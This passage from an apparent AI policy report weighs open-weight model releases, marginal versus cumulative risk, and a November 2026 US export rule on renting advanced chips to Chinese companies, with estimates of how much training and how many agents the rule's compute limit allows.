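Published weights also help researchers and defenders in ways that a hosted service can't easily match. AISI, which warns about the risks, uses them in its own safety research. Organisations can adapt an open-weight model to a particular job and run it without sending confidential data to the developer. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos calls that overstated.

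Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse their requests. It is weaker evidence that developers should publish every dangerous model, because they could meet some of this need by vetting defenders before an emergency and giving them access.

Publishing weights also makes users less dependent on American companies and the American government. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5, customers around the world lost the model within hours. No government could do that to someone who had already downloaded GLM-5.2. A country that Washington distrusts can use a published model to protect its power grid, even though Anthropic or OpenAI would probably refuse to serve it. For that country, the main advantage of a published model is the same lack of control that worries American officials.

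Such a country would still depend on foreign companies for better models. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing, it would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind. An old model that works is still better than a hosted one that the country may suddenly lose access to.

By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

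It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. Attackers who run a model themselves also leave no records with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model they used. Even when investigators do know, as with the DeepSeek models used in the ARTEX attacks, they have not established how much less the attackers would have achieved without the models.

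### Marginal risk and its weakness

Developers often defend an open release by arguing that similar models are already available. They judge the release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do. OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss. It compared the model with other open-weight models and concluded that publishing it would add little risk.

The reasoning is sound for a single decision. Marginal risk corresponds to the difference between p1 and p0 in the decision rule. If attackers can already download an equally good model, withholding the new one deprives legitimate users of it without stopping attackers.

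But a published model becomes part of the baseline for the next release, and nobody can remove it. Suppose, using invented figures, a government permits any release that raises an attack's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. The chance starts at 0.1%, as in the earlier example, with 20 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success.

| Releases so far | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
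|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 200 |
| 1 | 0.15% | 300 |
| 4 | 0.30% | 600 |
| 8 | 0.50% | 1,000 |

Each release passes the test, but together the releases add 800 expected deaths a year. The government would have blocked a single model that raised the chance from 0.1% to 0.5%. Wallace and colleagues warn in their own paper that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements".

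Recent models suggest how fast the baseline can rise. On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the following month, scored 32%. Moonshot could have described that eight-point gain as small. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Because Z.ai reported this score itself, it may not be strictly comparable, but the best open-weight score apparently more than doubled in about two months. A strict marginal test might have caught GLM-5.3, since its gain over Kimi K3 was too large to pass as minor, but the baseline had already risen by then.

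The test also lets developers use each other's expected releases to justify their own. If two companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to publish, each can conclude that its own release would change nothing. Both then publish, although neither model was available before. A company should therefore count only models that people can already download, not ones it expects a competitor to release.

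As with jailbreaks, comparing each new model with both the latest model and a fixed older one would reveal the accumulated risk. A society can use the total risk to decide how much to spend on defence, and the marginal risk to judge whether withholding one more model would help.

A developer's decision whether to publish weights matters most when its model would be the first open-weight model past a dangerous level, because marginal and total risk are then both high. An American limit on publishing weights would have bound American developers but not Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models set the baseline in the summer of 2026. The American developers could then have argued, with some justice, that equally capable Chinese models were already available. A limit on models that help with hacking would need China's agreement to have much effect. Agreement seems more likely for models that could help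 someone start a pandemic, because neither government could count on keeping the disease out of its own country.

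## Limiting computing power by the customer's country

The United States can make it harder for Moonshot and Z.ai to get the chips to train their next models, though it cannot stop them from publishing those models. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers of advanced chips have needed a US licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies from China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are far too few to train a leading model quickly but enough to run thousands of AI agents.

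### Renting instead of buying

The US government restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but its rules on renting them chips were less clear. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not expressly say whether this rule covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and Chinese companies rented time on chips they could not buy.

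Renting advanced chips is almost as good as owning them for training, because the customer can download the finished weights. BIS therefore describes its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), as "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS wants to keep restricted companies from training or running advanced models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

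The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement (2026). The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual attribution as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

### Who needs a licence

The rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The list also includes Nicaragua and Zimbabwe, whose companies seem unlikely to rent hundreds of AI chips, so in practice the rule mainly affects Chinese companies.

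Suppose a supplier is about to ship H100 chips to a large data centre in Germany. The table shows whether the supplier would need a licence under the new control if it knew the facts in the left column.

| Who will use the computing power | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company renting 500 chips | No |
| A Chinese company renting 1,000 chips | Yes |
| The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, renting 1,000 chips | Yes |
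| A French company renting 1,000 chips to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| A Chinese retailer using 1,000 chips only to recommend products | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS |

The first answer assumes that the Chinese company uses no more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS says an older control already requires a licence above that share, regardless of the number of chips.

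A company can't avoid the limit by dividing a large rental among "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single whole, because the rule adds up their computing power. The rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or supplies models to such a company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that suppliers will therefore have to learn more about their customers' own customers.

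Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. These checks resemble the ownership rules that AI developers set for their customers, but a chip seller has less contact with the people who eventually use its chips.

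Data centre operators that later start providing more than the limit to restricted companies must also get a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. Operators already over the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". In June, BIS had told legitimate operators that they could keep using their existing chips until further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

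The exemption for recommender systems covers software that only ranks, filters or suggests products and content, as online shops and social networks do. BIS thinks these systems do not pose the same threat. Software that generates text, images or code does not qualify. But the same chips can run either kind, so the data centre must make sure the customer does not switch. The rule's text is also inconsistent. Katten points out that elsewhere its introduction gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

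BIS will judge licence applications under the new control case by case, so the control is not a ban. It has done the same since January for direct sales to China of some chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200 (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company might therefore get a licence to buy chips and still need another to rent the same kind of chip in large numbers.

### The rule it replaced

The November rule formally rescinds BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries could get unlimited chips, while arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final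 Rule* (2025). That allocation equals about 50,000 H100 chips.

The Diffusion Rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This could have limited the renting of computing power, because a foreign data centre that trained such a model for a Chinese customer would have needed a licence to hand over the weights.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
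|---|---|---|
| What mainly decides access | The country receiving the chips | The home country of the company using them |
| Main limit | 790 million TPP by default for each country in the middle group | 12 million TPP for restricted companies at one data centre or a linked group |
| Same limit in H100 chips | About 50,000 | About 760 |
| Closed models' weights | Licence above 10^26 training operations | No such control |
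| Enforcement | None | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS still warned suppliers who rent out computing power to treat training AI models for Chinese companies as a sign of possible military or weapons use.

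WilmerHale calls the new limit "notably low" because an exception in the Diffusion Rule let exporters send a buyer more than twice as much without a licence. The exception allowed 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100 chips, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The comparison is uneven because the older exception was for buyers in the middle group of countries, while the new limit is for companies that the US government distrusts.

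When the government rescinded the control on weights, it removed the threshold on the models themselves and kept only a limit on the computing power used to make and run them. To stop a developer from sending a closed model's weights abroad now, it would probably need another legal tool, such as the private letter it used against Fable 5.

### What 760 chips can train

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A total of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equal to about 760 H100s. TechCrunch put the number at 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

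Chips work below their peak speed during training, partly because they wait for data from one another. Assuming 40% utilisation and rounding the peak to 10^15 operations a second, the chips perform:

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

| Training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an existing model (assumed size) | 10^23 | 4 days |
| A model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | About a year |
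| A model at the Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights | 10^26 | More than 10 years |

A developer would need about 29,000 chips, 38 times the limit, to finish the largest run in 100 days. Training with 8-bit operations would roughly double an H100's speed without changing its TPP, but the run would still take about five years within the limit. A Chinese company that depended on rented chips therefore could not train a leading model without a licence. Most large Chinese developers presumably have other chips, so the limit slows their training but does not stop it.

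If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, in two years the same 760 chips could match a present-day 10^26 model after about 16 months of training. But the best models will probably use more computing by then, so a company at the limit would be further behind its leading rivals.

The limit does little to stop a company from adapting a model that someone else trained. In the table's first row, a company downloads an open-weight model and makes it better at hacking in four days, using a thousandth of 10^26 operations.

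### What the same chips can run

Running a model takes far less computing than training it. To produce one token, a model performs roughly two operations for each active parameter (one it uses for that token). Chips usually run well below peak speed when generating text because they spend much of the time fetching data from memory. The estimates below assume 5–10% of peak speed and agents that each produce 50 tokens a second without pausing.

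| Active parameters | Share of peak speed | Tokens a second per chip | Agents running at once on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 10% | 1,700 | 25,000 |
| 100 billion | 5% | 250 | 3,800 |
| 500 billion | 5% | 50 | 760 |

The totals would be lower if agents had to read very long documents, and higher if they spent much of their time waiting for other programs to finish. Memory does not limit the totals, because 760 H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold about 20 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.

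In the middle case, a restricted company could run 3,800 agents without anyone needing a licence. The largest single state cyber operation on RAND's scale uses 1,000 specialists. Even if it took four agents to do one specialist's work, the company would have the equivalent of about 950 specialists.

The rule's treatment of linked data centres also restricts training more than use. Thousands of chips training one model need fast connections to exchange results constantly, but agents attacking different targets can run without them. A company could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres, as long as it was not the main user of any of them, and run about 35,000 agents. Holland & Knight's wording suggests that the limit applies to the combined use of all restricted companies at a data centre, so other Chinese customers might use up some of the allowance at each one.

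The limit does restrict services with many users, but a hacking operation needs much less computing power than they do. In the middle case, 760 chips produce about 16 billion tokens a day. If each user needs 5,000 tokens a day, that serves about 3 million people, which is too few for a popular Chinese chatbot.

To hold a company to 100 agents in the middle case, the government would have to lower the limit to 20 chips, or about 316,000 TPP. Many more ordinary customers would then need checking. TPP is also a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run because, like the computer limits of the 1990s, it ignores memory speed. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100 but faster memory, so it can usually run more agents.

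### Whether BIS can regulate rentals

BIS used to tell cloud companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. It also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule.

The government has a stronger case here than it had against Fable 5, because a chip shipped to Malaysia is clearly an export, and governments have long set conditions on how buyers use exported goods. The case is weaker when a data centre that already owns its chips takes on a Chinese customer. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" even though the chips stay where they are.

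BIS also says that some past rentals were illegal because the 2023 wording always covered a Chinese company that bought the chips for a data centre or used more than half of the centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. An operator that relied on the government's earlier advice has a reasonable complaint, and if BIS punishes such operators, others may be less willing to report themselves.

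### Five countries with extra restrictions

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on to prohibited users. The import figures help explain the choice of the four Asian countries, but not of Brazil.

A buyer headquartered in the United States needs no licence in these countries if the supplier files monthly reports. A Malaysian company building a data centre for local hospitals therefore needs a licence, while an American competitor does not. The government can reply that it has more power over American companies, which is true, and that it will consider each application on its merits. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists a country's own export controls and its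 cooperation with BIS among the factors in that review. Still, the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage that does not depend on how carefully each data centre checks its customers.

Chip buyers may also move to a sixth country. The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse status under US export law. Some governments may act before the US does. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

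### Checking customers abroad

Rented chips are even harder to inspect than the computers China bought in the 1990s, because the user may be in another country and can change tasks in seconds. BIS would have to monitor data centres around the world, including ones whose operators have never dealt with an American official.

The rule shifts much of this work to suppliers and data centres. An operator knows how many chips each customer rents, and would almost certainly notice one using 29,000 of them for three months. It may not know who owns that customer, especially if the customer is a reseller. Chinese laboratories have already used resellers to get access to Claude, although a large training run would be harder to hide than requests mixed together from thousands of accounts.

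The main threat to a foreign operator is losing access to future American chips. That should deter a company that plans to keep expanding, but it will do less to deter one that already has enough chips and earns most of its income from a Chinese customer.

### Chinese substitutes

A Chinese company that cannot rent Nvidia chips has more reason to buy from Huawei, and its money helps Huawei improve. Data centres in Southeast Asia might also choose Chinese chips to avoid the licences and customer checks. If enough of them did, American companies would lose sales, and the United States would eventually lose much of its power to set such limits.

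The government has also tried to close this route. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export law. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced chips made in foreign factories, though Holland & Knight expects it to disrupt some Israeli designers too. China was already building its own chip industry before this rule, so the rule would explain only part of the growth in substitutes.

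The limit lets Chinese companies with modest needs keep renting American chips, which reduces the problem somewhat. The large AI developers that the rule is meant to slow down still have the strongest reason to switch to Chinese chips, and their orders would help a Chinese chipmaker most. Slowing their training for a few years might be worth the help to Chinese chipmakers if the United States used the time well, but the case for the rule gets weaker as Chinese chips improve.

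### Small groups under the limit

A terrorist group would rarely come near the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. To run a model as large as Kimi K3, it might rent 48 H100 chips, which would hold the weights with some memory to spare. Their combined TPP would be about 760,000, or 6% of the limit. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, they would cost about $86,000 a month, which an organised group with $1 million for an operation could afford. A smaller model would need only a few chips, and a group that used a hosted service would not need to rent any.

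Checking where a customer is headquartered, like using developers' country lists, is a poor way to exclude terrorist groups. Boko Haram's home country, Nigeria, is not a restricted country. A data centre's customer checks might expose a front company, but they are meant to find owners in restricted countries, not terrorists.

A computing limit works best against a state, or a large company working for one, that is training a leading model, because the training needs a great deal of computing and the amount is hard to hide. A terrorist group can wait for somebody else to do the training. But Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so if the limit slows their training, terrorists may have to wait longer than the present four to seven months for a model that matches a restricted one.
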